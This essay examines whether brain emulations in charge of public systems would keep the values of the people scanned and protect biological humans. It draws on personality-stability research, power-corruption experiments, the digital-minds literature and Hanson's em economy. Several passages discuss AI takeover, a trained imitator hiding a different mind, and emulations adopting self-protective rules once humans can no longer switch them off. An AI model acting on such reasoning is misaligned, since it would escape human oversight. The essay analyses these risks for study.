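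Hormones matter as well. *Neuropsychiatric Adverse Effects of Synthetic Glucocorticoids* (Koning, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2023) pooled research on drugs that imitate the stress hormone cortisol. Among users, 22% had depression, 11% had mania and 52% showed changes in behaviour. These figures probably overstate the drugs' effects, since they include people who would have been unwell anyway, and 25 of the 31 cohort studies had a high risk of bias. *Oral glucocorticoids and the risk of psychiatric and suicidal behaviour outcomes* suggests smaller effects. It compared treated and untreated periods within each person, using Swedish records of 1.1 million people. Treatment raised the rate of specialist care for depressive disorders by only 8% and for anxiety disorders by 25%. Counting specialist care would miss people who merely became irritable at home, so mild changes may still be common.

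The finding closest to Brandt's job concerns sleep. In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) kept volunteers awake for a night and asked how willing they would be to help in various situations. The average score of the 23 people analysed fell from 3.88 to 3.59, and 78% of them became less willing. Willingness to help fell as much for friends as for strangers, and changes in mood or effort didn't explain the drop. The team also examined over three million American charitable donations and found that amounts fell by about 10% in the week when the clocks go forward, but not in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks.

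An emulation might not need to sleep as people do, but its program would have to reproduce whatever sleep does for a brain, including consolidating memories. If the program did this slightly badly, Brandt's emulation could remain a competent administrator but become a little less inclined to help people.

Genetic evidence is weaker. Researchers have linked a change of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in how people think, but the effects are small and disputed. Still, they suggest that the scan may need to record which version of a protein a person has, as well as how her neurons connect.

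### Parts that nobody copied

Suppose the team has a good model of how Brandt's neurons fire but cannot work out how one class of synapses changes over weeks. The team could substitute a small neural network for the missing rule and train that network until the whole emulation behaves properly.

If the team has a week of behaviour to compare the emulation with, every rule that agrees with the true one for that week will score equally well, so the data can't show which rule is true. The choice of score will probably make the true rule even harder to identify, because it is much easier to check whether an emulation remembers a list or finishes a report than whether it learns the way a human does.

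The emulation might match the scanned person for half a minute, or for a month, and then slowly diverge from her. A part of the visual system that wasn't hers might do limited damage, but a learning rule that wasn't hers would keep rewriting the connections that the scan had copied correctly, so less of the emulation would come from her as it gained experience. If training had rewarded it for getting through paperwork, it might become very good at closing cases and gradually stop worrying about the ones it had misjudged.

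Training the network on Brandt's own recorded behaviour would help, since it would then learn to match her rather than to be competent in general. But Wyeth discusses an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a program that imitates a person to an alien actress. Brandt only has to act, but a program learning to imitate her has to estimate how probable each of her actions was, because a single wrong guess doesn't show whether she might easily have done what it guessed. Estimating probabilities takes more work than acting, and a copy of Brandt would have to run itself many times and count the results. Training might therefore favour a different sort of mind that predicts Brandt better than she could. It could imitate her perfectly in familiar situations, and nobody would know what it would do in a new one.

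Wyeth accepts the objection and proposes a way round it. If the program's inputs fully determine the person's next action, predicting that action takes no more ability than she has. So he would train the program on recordings of her brain alongside her behaviour, which makes her next action much easier to predict. Because the program could then just read off a decision she had already made, he would supply older and older recordings as training went on. He would also start from an untrained network rather than a large existing model, so that the program would not begin much smarter than the person.

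Wyeth designed this method to build an emulation gradually, without a scan, but a team could also use it to patch one. The method is only a sketch, and nobody has tried it on a person. One commenter pointed out that machine learning is known to do badly in situations unlike its training data, which are the situations that matter here. Wyeth replied that both practice and theory are improving. In Brandt's case, the team would also have to make the recordings and decide how much detail was enough before the scan destroyed her brain.

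### How much do adults change anyway?

Even a perfect copy would change over time, because people do. Psychologists often measure stability by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart and correlating the answers. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones.

The best evidence on values comes from *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and measured nine values, including power and benevolence (concern for the people close to you). Researchers have studied the "Big Five" personality traits more than values: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues,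 2021) measured these traits in Mexican-origin adults, also over 12 years. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered a far longer interval by tracing Scots whose teachers had rated them as schoolchildren. It also reviews earlier long studies, two of which appear below.

| Source | People | Interval | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
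| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 and over | 12 years | Nine values | 0.38 (power) to 0.48 (self-direction) |
| Atherton and colleagues | 1,110 Mexican-origin adults | 12 years | Big Five traits | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Earlier study in Harris and colleagues | 99 men, from middle age to about 77 | 30 years | 13 personality scales | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| Earlier study in Harris and colleagues | Harvard alumni, from about 22 to 67 | 45 years | Three traits | 0.19 to 0.38 |
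| Harris and colleagues | 174 Scots, from 14 to 77 | 63 years | Six characteristics | No significant correlation |

The bottom row exaggerates the change because teachers gave the first ratings, while the participants and their friends or relatives gave the second. When Harris and colleagues allowed for differences between raters, they found significant stability in one characteristic, steadiness of mood.

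The Dutch figures also look worse than they are. Answers from neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, correlated at only about 0.53, and the three-year gaps gave nearly the same result as the one-year gaps. Values can't be changing that fast and then hardly changing for two years, so most of the shortfall must be noise in the answers. Dividing the average 12-year correlation by the short-term one removes most of this noise:

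0.44 / 0.53 ≈ 0.83

The same calculation gives about 0.78 for benevolence and 0.80 for power. Over a decade or so, then, adults mostly keep their values.

But an emulation might live through much more than a decade. If the correlation with the starting point shrank to 0.83 of its previous value every 11 years, it would fall below 0.2 after a century. An emulation running at five times human speed would live through that century in 20 calendar years, and one running at a hundred times human speed would do so in one year. Nobody has data on a 150-year-old, and real drift might slow down or stop over a period longer than almost any human life.

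People also vary a lot around the average. When Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020, the median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. Some of those people may have answered carelessly, and others may really have changed. We can't tell from Brandt's reputation for fairness which group she would belong to.

The direction of change is more encouraging. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panel studies that lasted 18 and 26 years. As people aged, they cared more about others and about order and tradition, and less about status and success. If emulations changed in the same way, they would become safer over time. However, the evidence covers few countries. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two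 research projects, one Dutch and one German, that take a true lifespan approach to adult values.

An emulation might also not mellow at all. Leijen and colleagues list three likely causes of value change in adults: social upheaval, physical decline, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. Brandt's emulation would have no ageing body, and might have no family life or prospect of retiring.

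An emulation would have different experiences from the person who was scanned. If Halina had dinner with Tomas every week, her emulation, running at a hundred times human speed, would wait almost two subjective years between dinners and find each one painfully slow. Its main companions would be other emulations. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica of a brain may behave in unintended ways when given different inputs, and point out that even identical twins can lead very different lives.

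Copying the emulation and letting the copies vote would protect Brandt's values only against random drift. If a hundred copies drifted in random directions, they would still be close to Brandt on average. But all hundred would share any mistake in the learning rules, so they would drift the same way and agree with one another throughout. Selection could also bias the vote. If the hospital keeps copying whichever Brandt clears the most cases, the clan will come to consist of Brandts who care about clearing cases, even if no individual copy ever changes its mind.

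Deliberate self-modification could be much faster than any of this. Wyeth thinks an emulation could safely write itself software tools that work for reasons it understands, as a programmer does now. He doubts such tools would be enough to compete with other AI, so the emulation would eventually have to improve its own thinking. He treats doing that without losing its values as an unsolved problem. Each version might approve of the next, yet the changes could add up to values that would have appalled the first version.

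### Changes she would accept

A change in an emulation's values is not always a failure. Suppose Brandt always gave hospital beds to whoever had waited longest. After studying the outcomes for ten subjective years, her emulation decides that the sickest should go first. Brandt might well have agreed if she had seen the same evidence before the scan. Suppose instead that a fault in the emulation's simulated sleep slowly makes it less willing to help, and it comes to regard its former kindness as naive. Brandt would not have agreed to that change, however sensible it seems to the emulation.

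So the useful test is whether the person who was scanned would approve of the change if she understood both the new values and how they came about. The emulation's own approval is much weaker evidence, because almost any mind will tend to approve of the values it has now.

Commenters on Wyeth's essay argued over how often people pass this test. One was sure he had held different values ten years earlier, and expected a faster copy to diverge quickly. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter guessed that about 70% of this impression is tautology, because people value what they currently value. He put another 20% down to a habit of justifying past decisions, and only 10% to real agreement between past and present selves. He could imagine hundreds of years of drift turning him into someone he would find horrifying.

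Wyeth replied, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The commenter bet that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted him to spend his money on sweets and toys. Wyeth said that he had wanted to play with swords and still does, and more seriously that minds become much more stable after childhood. The commenter agreed, but said that adults still change over decades and are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

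The research supports parts of both positions. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis with stability data on 178,503 people, found that personality does become more stable through early life, as Wyeth said, but that its stability increases little after age 25. Adults therefore keep changing at a roughly steady rate, and over a very long life those changes add up.

People also seem to underestimate such change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and they placed the Big Five personality traits among the most stable. In data on 166,971 people, those traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and neuroticism by 0.40,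 while agreeableness rose by 0.22. These findings suggest that someone volunteering for emulation would underestimate how much the copy would change, though the survey asked about people in general and so doesn't show that Wyeth is wrong about himself.

Nobody can ask a person's younger self whether they approve of the older one, so these studies lack that check. An emulation's operators could do it by keeping the file from the day of the scan, running it for an hour and asking the copy what it thinks of its successor. The copy would also be at its most faithful, because a faulty learning rule would have had almost no time to change it. But it would have to rely on what others told it, and a successor with a century more experience could probably persuade it to accept a lot.

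### What the original could count on

The original person could survive if engineers built the emulation by Wyeth's gradual method, which avoids a destructive scan. For the first few decades of the emulation's subjective time, she could reasonably expect it to want her alive, provided it was faithful and well treated. Weak sufficiency requires only that some affection survives, and the evidence on adult values makes that likely. She should not expect the emulation to keep wanting exactly what she wants. Her own values would also change, at a different speed and for different reasons, so their values could diverge even if each approved of every change in itself.

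The length of this grace period depends on how fast the hardware runs the emulation. Thirty subjective years last six calendar years at five times human speed, and less than four months at a hundred times. A slow emulation would therefore be a much safer guardian for her than a fast one, but speed is one of the main reasons for wanting emulated overseers.

Halina Brandt's scan killed her, so she depends on her emulation to carry out her wishes. It remembers what she wanted but may come to disagree. If she wanted Tomas looked after, the emulation has that reason to protect him for as long as it shares her wish. Even an emulation that stayed perfectly loyal to Halina would protect strangers only as far as she cared about them.

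## Would human values lead emulations to protect other people?

Hardly anyone except Tomas Brandt would have a relative in charge of the planner, so most people's safety would depend on how an emulation treats strangers. The usual reason for optimism is that an emulation would have human values, which can mean that it wants what humans want or that it wants other people to have those things too. Halina Brandt's emulation would want company, respect and interesting work, and it might also want these for other people. But sharing human desires isn't enough to make it protect them, since two people who both want the last seat in a lifeboat may fight over it.

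### Human desires and concern for humans

Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* argues against emulation on the grounds that uploads are not aligned with people, because people are not aligned with one another. Joseph Stalin had human desires, and the citizens of Russia suffered because of them. If sharing human desires made people safe for each other, they would not need locks or police. People do sometimes want another person's good almost as much as their own, but this is unusual enough to have its own name, love. Dearnaley's truly aligned agent would have no self-interest and would want to survive only so that it could keep helping, a standard that even very good parents do not meet.

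Wyeth is far more hopeful about emulation, but he agrees with much of this. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he rejects the idea that everyone shares a set of "human values", and he advocates only aligning one mind with one person. He observes that altruists usually care about strangers much less than the strangers care about themselves, and that parents care about their children but also mould them to want what the parents want. Close friends do better, and he suspects that friends are close to the extent that they can simulate each other's minds in detail. If he is right, people care much less about those they are not close to, and an emulation could simulate almost nobody in that much detail.

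Still, whoever controls the planner doesn't have to be morally perfect for Tomas to be protected. Dearnaley accepts that most people, apart from the few per cent who are psychopaths, have a conscience and a sense of fairness. That makes them less dangerous than a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips because it cares about nothing else.

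Even a little concern makes a big difference. Suppose an emulation counts a stranger's good at a fraction w of its own. It can gain C by doing something that costs the stranger B, measured on the same scale. It will hold back if

wB > C

A paperclip maximizer has w = 0, so it would kill for any gain. With w = 0.001, an emulation would only kill a stranger with 50 years left to live if it gained something it valued more than 18 extra days of its own life. Most people probably care more about strangers than that, and many have an aversion to killing that doesn't depend on this calculation. But an emulation with w = 0.001 would take a stranger's savings for a modest gain, because the stranger's loss, B, is smaller. Ordinary conscience therefore protects people's lives much better than their property or votes.

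The paperclip maximizer may also be the wrong comparison, since a trained AI could turn out much better. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a self-described rough note, argues that current AI models are kinder and more honest than most people. Developers mostly reward good behaviour, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness. The note says this advantage will probably weaken as future training puts more emphasis on getting tasks done, and acknowledges that an AI's values are harder to predict than a person's. But someone who seizes power is more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, which means that w is negative in the inequality above. The note tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

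A LessWrong commenter on the same note recalled that various people there had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation, though no data could settle this. The point about who seizes power matters less for Brandt, whom a government appointed, than for an emulation that took control by force. Her case depends more on how power would affect a decent person who already had it.

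### Giving students power over each other

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a 1972 experiment in which David Kipnis had 28 MBA students supervise a simulated task and told half of them that they had institutional powers to use on their subordinates. Kipnis concluded that power makes people self-serving.

Observing real leaders can't show whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be the ones who seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. Their first experiment included 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom were leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to split points, which the experimenters exchanged for cash, while followers sat in the same room.

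By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. Leaders had either one follower or three. The leader could give up 10 points so that followers got more, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the followers' combined points by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points and reduce the followers' combined points by 180. Both ways of taking extra points reduced the group's total.

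In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues reused the design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who took extra for themselves. The first results column contains estimates from a statistical model, and the second comes directly from the published counts.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
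|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

More followers and more options each made leaders greedier in the Swiss experiment, but only the extra option did in the later one. Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with three followers gave less weight to moral principle when tested on unrelated dilemmas, but these leaders didn't take more money.

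The number of followers is an awkward measure of power, because leaders with more followers also did less harm to each one. If a leader takes 50 points, a single follower loses 60, but three followers lose only 20 each. The fourth option is easier to interpret because it only increases the temptation.

Even that result depends on excluding 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that they could have worked out who their followers were. When Giurge and colleagues included these leaders, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can identify the people they affect. If so, an emulation that made decisions about millions of people through a planner would lose this restraint.

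In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the selfish option, and everyone saw the result. The experimenters then appointed 168 leaders, who each made fifteen decisions in three stages. All started with one follower. At the second stage, 72 leaders gained two more followers, and at the third, those 72 could also take much more for themselves.

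Among leaders who hadn't called the selfish option responsible, 47% of those whose power stayed low never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. More than half of the leaders with little power had therefore broken their own rule too. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but gaining power still made them more selfish. Most of that effect came with the extra option, which offered a bigger prize. The estimated chance that a leader in the high-power group would choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, and then to 39% with the extra option.

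Selfishness also grew more in powerful leaders with high testosterone. In an emulation, testosterone would be a number in a program. But the team measured the hormone and did not change it, so the result doesn't show that lowering the number would make a ruler kinder.

### Generous to one person, greedy with sixteen

*Selfish to the Masses* describes a "Big Robber" game involving 640 students. In standard games with a single partner, most behaved generously, giving money even to partners who could not retaliate. Half of the students could also take up to half the earnings of 16 other participants, which came to about €100. More than half of those given this option took the maximum, over 80% took at least a third, and almost nobody declined.

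The essay's explanation is that people dislike inequality but also like money, and that a crowd changes the balance between the two. Suppose a robber and n victims each start with an amount e, and the robber takes a fraction s from every victim. The robber gains sne. If people judge inequality by comparing shares of the total, the gap between the robber and an average victim is

(1 + sn)/(n + 1) − (1 − s)/(n + 1) = s

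So the gain grows with each additional victim, while the gap stays the same. In the essay's example, a robber who takes half from 16 people ends up with 53% of the money, against 3% for each victim. On this account, an emulation that could take one cent from each of eight billion people would collect $80 million and hardly notice any inequality.

Comparing shares of the total makes inequality look smaller than comparing ratios does. The robber in the example ends up with 18 times as much as each victim, which might bother someone who thought in ratios. But the behaviour needs explaining whichever measure is used. Someone's kindness to individuals is evidently a poor guide to how they will treat a crowd, and an emulation in charge of a country's hospitals and power grid would know nearly everyone only as part of a crowd.

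Much less weight should go to the many studies that ask people to recall a time when they had power, then look for changes in how they think or behave. Giurge and colleagues object that this method hints at what the experimenter expects. The results have also been hard to reproduce. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to confirm that power makes people worse at seeing others' points of view. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in the first two the standard methods did not even make people feel more powerful. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, reply that the method's effects depend on how easily people recall the episode. They may be right, but the evidence from games with real money does not depend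 on recall.

### From classroom games to government

Like the leaders in these games, an emulation with unchecked control of the planner would have complete discretion over people who couldn't respond, but the two situations have little else in common.

The stakes in these games were tiny. In Giurge and colleagues' version, the leader gained €2.50 from the ordinary selfish choice. A student who takes €2.50 at a classmate's expense, when the rules allow it and the experimenter provided the money, has not shown any willingness to evict that classmate from their home, and might be horrified by the idea. The games therefore can't show how often an emulation would let people die.

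In other ways the games may understate the danger. The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes, but an emulation could hold power for decades of subjective time, surrounded by copies that shared its opinion of itself. The students also couldn't use what they took to gain more power, whereas a ruler can use one year's gains to make the next year's easier.

The subjects were young European students, mostly in business schools, so they may not resemble an experienced administrator like Brandt. The experiments are most useful as a warning against judging her by what she says. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, almost everyone knew and said what a responsible leader would do, but most did something else once they could profit from it. An interview in which Brandt's emulation promised to be fair would be weak evidence of how it would behave in office.

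### When fairness becomes the danger

So far, the gain C has gone to the emulation. But an emulation that cares about others will count their gains too, and some of those others may be minds that can live on far less than Tomas can. The emulation might then decide against him even if it has no selfish motive.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) develop this problem in terms of welfare efficiency, the amount of well-being a given quantity of resources produces in a given kind of mind. They call a mind with superhuman welfare efficiency a super-beneficiary and describe nine ways digital minds might become one. Three of these apply to an unedited emulation: fast copying, high speed, and a low cost of living, since it needs no food or housing and suffers no disease. Most of the others, such as bliss beyond anything a human brain can feel or preferences that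 are very easy to satisfy, would require someone to design a new mind or edit an old one.

Brandt's profession illustrates the danger. Health services already refuse treatments that cost too much for each year of life they add, because the same money would save more patients elsewhere. The officials who make these decisions are usually conscientious. Brandt's emulation could care about Tomas as much as it cares about anyone else and still conclude that the resources keeping him alive would do more good if they went to emulations.

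For the first emulations, though, the argument favors biological humans. At djbinder's estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulation costs 17,500 times as much as someone who lives on $20,000 a year. An early emulation that cared only about welfare per dollar should switch itself off and support 17,500 people with the savings. Neither Shulman and Bostrom nor djbinder makes this comparison, which uses $20,000 as an illustrative cost of living. The table extends the calculation.

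| Cost of one subjective hour | Cost of one subjective year | Comparison with a person living on $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (human speed) | $350 million | One emulation costs as much as 17,500 people |
| $8,000 (five times human speed, same chips) | $70 million | One emulation costs as much as 3,500 people |
| $2.28 | $20,000 | Equal |
| $0.02 | $175 | One person costs as much as 114 emulations |

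The argument against Tomas applies only once an emulation costs less than about $2.28 per subjective hour. Starting from $40,000, the cost would have to halve about 14 times, which would take about 28 years if it halved every two years. Distilling each emulation into a smaller imitation could reduce the cost to that level much sooner, but then the minds with the best claim to Tomas's resources might be the least like the people who were scanned.

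Shulman and Bostrom imagine a much larger gap, in which the energy needed to sustain a human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. To reach that ratio at the prices above, an emulation would have to cost about two cents an hour to run, roughly two million times less than djbinder's estimate for the first emulations.

These sums assume that a year of emulated life is as good as a year of Tomas's. The comparison is invalid if emulations feel nothing, but the emulations in charge would decide that question, and they are unlikely to conclude that they feel nothing. The cost of supporting Tomas could also rise if emulations bid up the price of energy and land, which would make the reversal come sooner.

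### Equal shares could be enough to starve him

A strict utilitarian would always choose whatever produces the most total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom say this would mean handing everything to the super-beneficiaries and letting humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Few people are strict utilitarians, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that widely held principles can also cause serious problems, including the principle that welfare payments shouldn't discriminate.

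Suppose a country spends $200 billion a year on a basic income, which gives each of its ten million people $20,000. If 990 million emulations then become citizens with an equal claim, the same budget gives everyone $200. That is enough to run an emulation for a year at two cents an hour, but Tomas, a biological human, runs out of money in less than four days. This happens even though nobody has robbed him or given his welfare less weight than anyone else's. The government could save him by paying humans more or by limiting how many emulations people create, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that both measures would violate principles that many people hold.

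*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes the fair complaint that the paper conflates a single mind that gets more from resources than any human could with a large number of minds that collectively outweigh humans. Cheap, unedited emulations outweigh Tomas mainly by their numbers.

Many people deny that many small benefits can together outweigh a life, but they usually accept that a rescuer who can't save everyone should save the larger group. If 114 emulations would be switched off for good without the resources that support Tomas, each of them has as much to lose as he does, and ordinary triage favours saving them.

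If nobody has made those 114 emulations yet, Tomas's position is much better. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, nobody has a duty to create new minds at Tomas's expense. The strict version has few supporters, since it would also mean that people have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. It also stops protecting Tomas as soon as someone makes the emulations. Even before then, existing emulations could use his resources to run faster and so live more subjective years.

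### Would abundance make him affordable?

Emulations might spare biological humans because doing so would take only a small share of their resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian should find the third almost exactly as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as getting everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The third division would also be a sensible hedge for an emulation unsure of its moral theory.

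The compromise depends on that growth happening first. Supporting eight billion people at $20,000 each would cost $160 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. For this to be 0.01% of output, the economy would have to be more than ten thousand times its present size. The same fraction of today's output would give each person less than two dollars a year. If emulations became cheap long before the world became that rich, humans would be most at risk in the years between.

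Even enormous wealth might not persuade an emulation to support humans if it cares about how many lives resources can sustain. If emulations multiplied until each could barely pay for its own computing, a larger economy would only mean more emulations. If running an emulation cost two cents an hour, the money needed to support Tomas could still run 114 of them, and the money needed to support all eight billion people could run about 900 billion. Abundance shrinks the share of resources that humans need, but it doesn't change how many emulations could live on the same resources. So if those resources would produce far more welfare for emulations than for humans, abundance is a reason to protect humans only for rulers who care about how large a share humans use.

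Abundance might do more to restrain a selfish ruler. Forethought suggests that someone who already rules the world and has everything they want has less reason to mistreat others. Dearnaley doubts that virtual palaces would satisfy a virtual dictator. Dictators also want admiration and obedience, and they rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. Both could be right, since a dictator with unlimited wealth wouldn't need Tomas's food but might still want to silence him.

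### Kinship, respect and attachment to what exists

People may support their relatives despite a very large welfare gap. They spend heavily on a dying parent without asking how many strangers the money would have saved, and Brandt's emulation might likewise support Tomas at any price. But kinship covers few people. If each original cared personally about 150 others, a thousand originals with no friends in common would cover 150,000 people, or about 0.002% of the world's population. Covering everyone would take more than 50 million originals, even if their circles never overlapped. The tie also weakens over time, and Tomas's great-grandchildren would be near-strangers to his sister's emulation.

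Emulations' loyalty to their own community could work against biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and that people might feel closer to digital administrators and assistants than to humans on the other side of the world. Emulations could likewise feel closer to one another, and if they spent most of their subjective time together, they would have little reason to regard biological humans as part of their community.

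Respect, by contrast, sets limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefits. Many views of this kind treat giving away your own property as admirable but optional, and giving away someone else's as wrong. An absolute rule against killing or robbing Tomas would apply whether one emulation or a billion stood to benefit. Of the moral reasons to spare strangers, respect holds up best when the gap is large.

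But most people's rules aren't absolute. Governments run by decent people flood villages to build reservoirs, but they compensate and rehouse the villagers. They would not drown the villagers to save the cost of moving them. If emulations reasoned like this, Tomas could lose his flat if the gap were large enough, but probably not his life. Respect also protects what he has better than what he needs from others. An emulation that would never steal his savings might still vote to end his state pension, because it saw this as declining to give him something rather than taking something away.

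Attachment to things that already exist offers a different kind of protection. Shulman and Bostrom note that societies commonly think it acceptable to support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. People who care for an elderly man value him in particular, while people who pay to protect white rhinos mostly want the species to exist and would be satisfied with a few well-guarded herds. If emulations valued biological humans as they value their own grandparents, everyone now alive would have some claim to protection. If they valued humanity as an interesting species, a reserve of a few thousand people would be enough. That reserve would cost so little that almost no welfare gap could threaten it, but Tomas would have no particular reason to expect a place in it.

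Emulations have a further reason to be careful with the welfare-efficiency argument: it would eventually apply to them. An unedited emulation inherits the boredom, grief and limited pleasures of an evolved brain, so a designed mind could probably get more well-being from the same chips. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour erasing "obsolete" digital minds and replacing them with newer ones. If Brandt's emulation agreed that inefficient minds should make way for efficient ones, it would be agreeing to its own deletion. This gives it good reason to support a rule that protects existing minds whatever they cost to run, and more so as newer minds improve.

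That rule would cover Tomas if emulations applied it consistently. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a test under which two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Emulations would want biological humans to accept this principle while humans could still switch them off. Once humans lost that power, emulations could adopt a narrower rule that protected every existing mind on a chip but no one else.

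## How much power would biological humans keep?

Biological humans can insist on protective rules only while they have something emulations need. Today even a ruler who cares nothing about ordinary people needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Emulations could do all of that themselves. How much power biological humans would lose depends on how cheaply emulations can copy themselves, how fast they run, and how well they cooperate.

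### Hanson's emulation economy

*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) summarizes the future described in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. In that future, the population of emulations grows toward trillions, and competition drives their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. The economy doubles every month or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. Most emulations are copies of fewer than a thousand very capable people, and they typically run a thousand times faster than a human. They live in a few dense cities full of hot computers, while humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live in comfortable retirement on their investments in the emulation economy.

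The blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* explains why Hanson expects such fast growth. Today's factories take about one to three months to make a set of machines as valuable and varied as their own. A shortage of skilled workers keeps the economy from growing at that pace, and copying emulations would end the shortage. At one doubling a month, a thousand emulations would become a trillion in two and a half years, provided that the hardware needed for each one first became vastly cheaper than it would be for the early emulations.

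Hanson also assumed that trained AI would need two to four centuries to overtake people at most jobs, so emulations would get there first. Trained AI now looks likely to get there before emulations. If it does most of the work, there may be only a few emulations, acting as its overseers or owners, which makes the trillions of emulated workers in Hanson's forecast less likely. Tomas's wage would still fall, because any cheap substitute for his labour would lower it.

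### Copies and wages

In 1994, Hanson explained why wages would fall with the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. A lender pays for the hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than that minimum, she keeps making copies, and their competition for work lowers wages. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to live this way, a few willing ones could fill the profession with their copies, unless they were so few that they could agree to keep wages up.

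To see when this would cost Tomas his job, suppose an emulation costs p dollars per subjective hour to run and works two hours out of every three. It must earn 1.5p for each hour worked. Tomas works 2,000 hours a year and needs $10 an hour to earn $20,000. If they are equally good at the job, the emulation can undercut him when

1.5p < 10, so p < $6.67

The first emulations, at an estimated $40,000 an hour, would cost far too much to compete with Tomas for work. If the cost fell to $6.67 an hour, he would lose his wage, though he would still cost less to support than an emulation until the cost reached $2.28. An employer who started each shift with a rested copy and deleted it when it tired would get paid work out of nearly every hour, which would raise the $6.67 threshold toward $10.

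Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers because early emulations might lack good bodies. But he doubted that humans could keep a specialty for long. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that people and ordinary machines are so different that each is better at many tasks. Emulations, however, are so similar to people that if they are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them.

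Copying would also mean that copies of very few people do most of the work. If a scan costs much more than a copy, Hanson expects billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads to fill almost every kind of job. On the 2026 estimates, a scan would cost billions of dollars and a copy would need no new scan, so scans seem likely to cost much more than copies. Hanson thinks delaying emulation would make the concentration worse, because cheaper computers would give the first uploads a bigger lead over later ones. His later forecast of a trillion emulations from a thousand originals implies an average of a billion copies per original.

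### Living on investments

Suppose Tomas has $100,000 in funds that grow as fast as an economy that doubles every month. After a year he has

$100,000 × 2¹² = $409.6 million

His neighbour, who has no savings, still has nothing after twelve doublings and earns no wage. Writing about robot economies in general, Hanson warned that people "without sufficient assets, insurance, or charity could starve."

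Hanson's 1994 argument that nearly everyone could gain from emulation required most people to hold a similar mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. Few people hold such a mix. Most people's largest asset is their ability to work, which would lose its value. Hanson suggested letting people swap fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do this early, since nobody will pay much for a share of a wage that is about to disappear, and he told MIT IDE that the change could happen within five years of starting.

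If people failed to prepare, he wanted governments to tax emulations and copies rather than ban them, and to give the money to those who lost out. If the economy doubled every month for a year, a 1% tax would then raise about 41 times what the entire economy produced at the start, so feeding the neighbour would be easy. But Hanson notes that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Emulations that earn barely enough to keep running have nothing to spare, so if the tax took 1% of the resources that support a trillion of them, there would be room for ten billion fewer.

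Tomas might also have no more influence with $410 million than he had before, because his money and the economy would both have grown to 4,096 times their original size. If his investments doubled only every three months, he would be 16 times as rich after a year, but his share of the economy would have shrunk to 1/256 of what it was.

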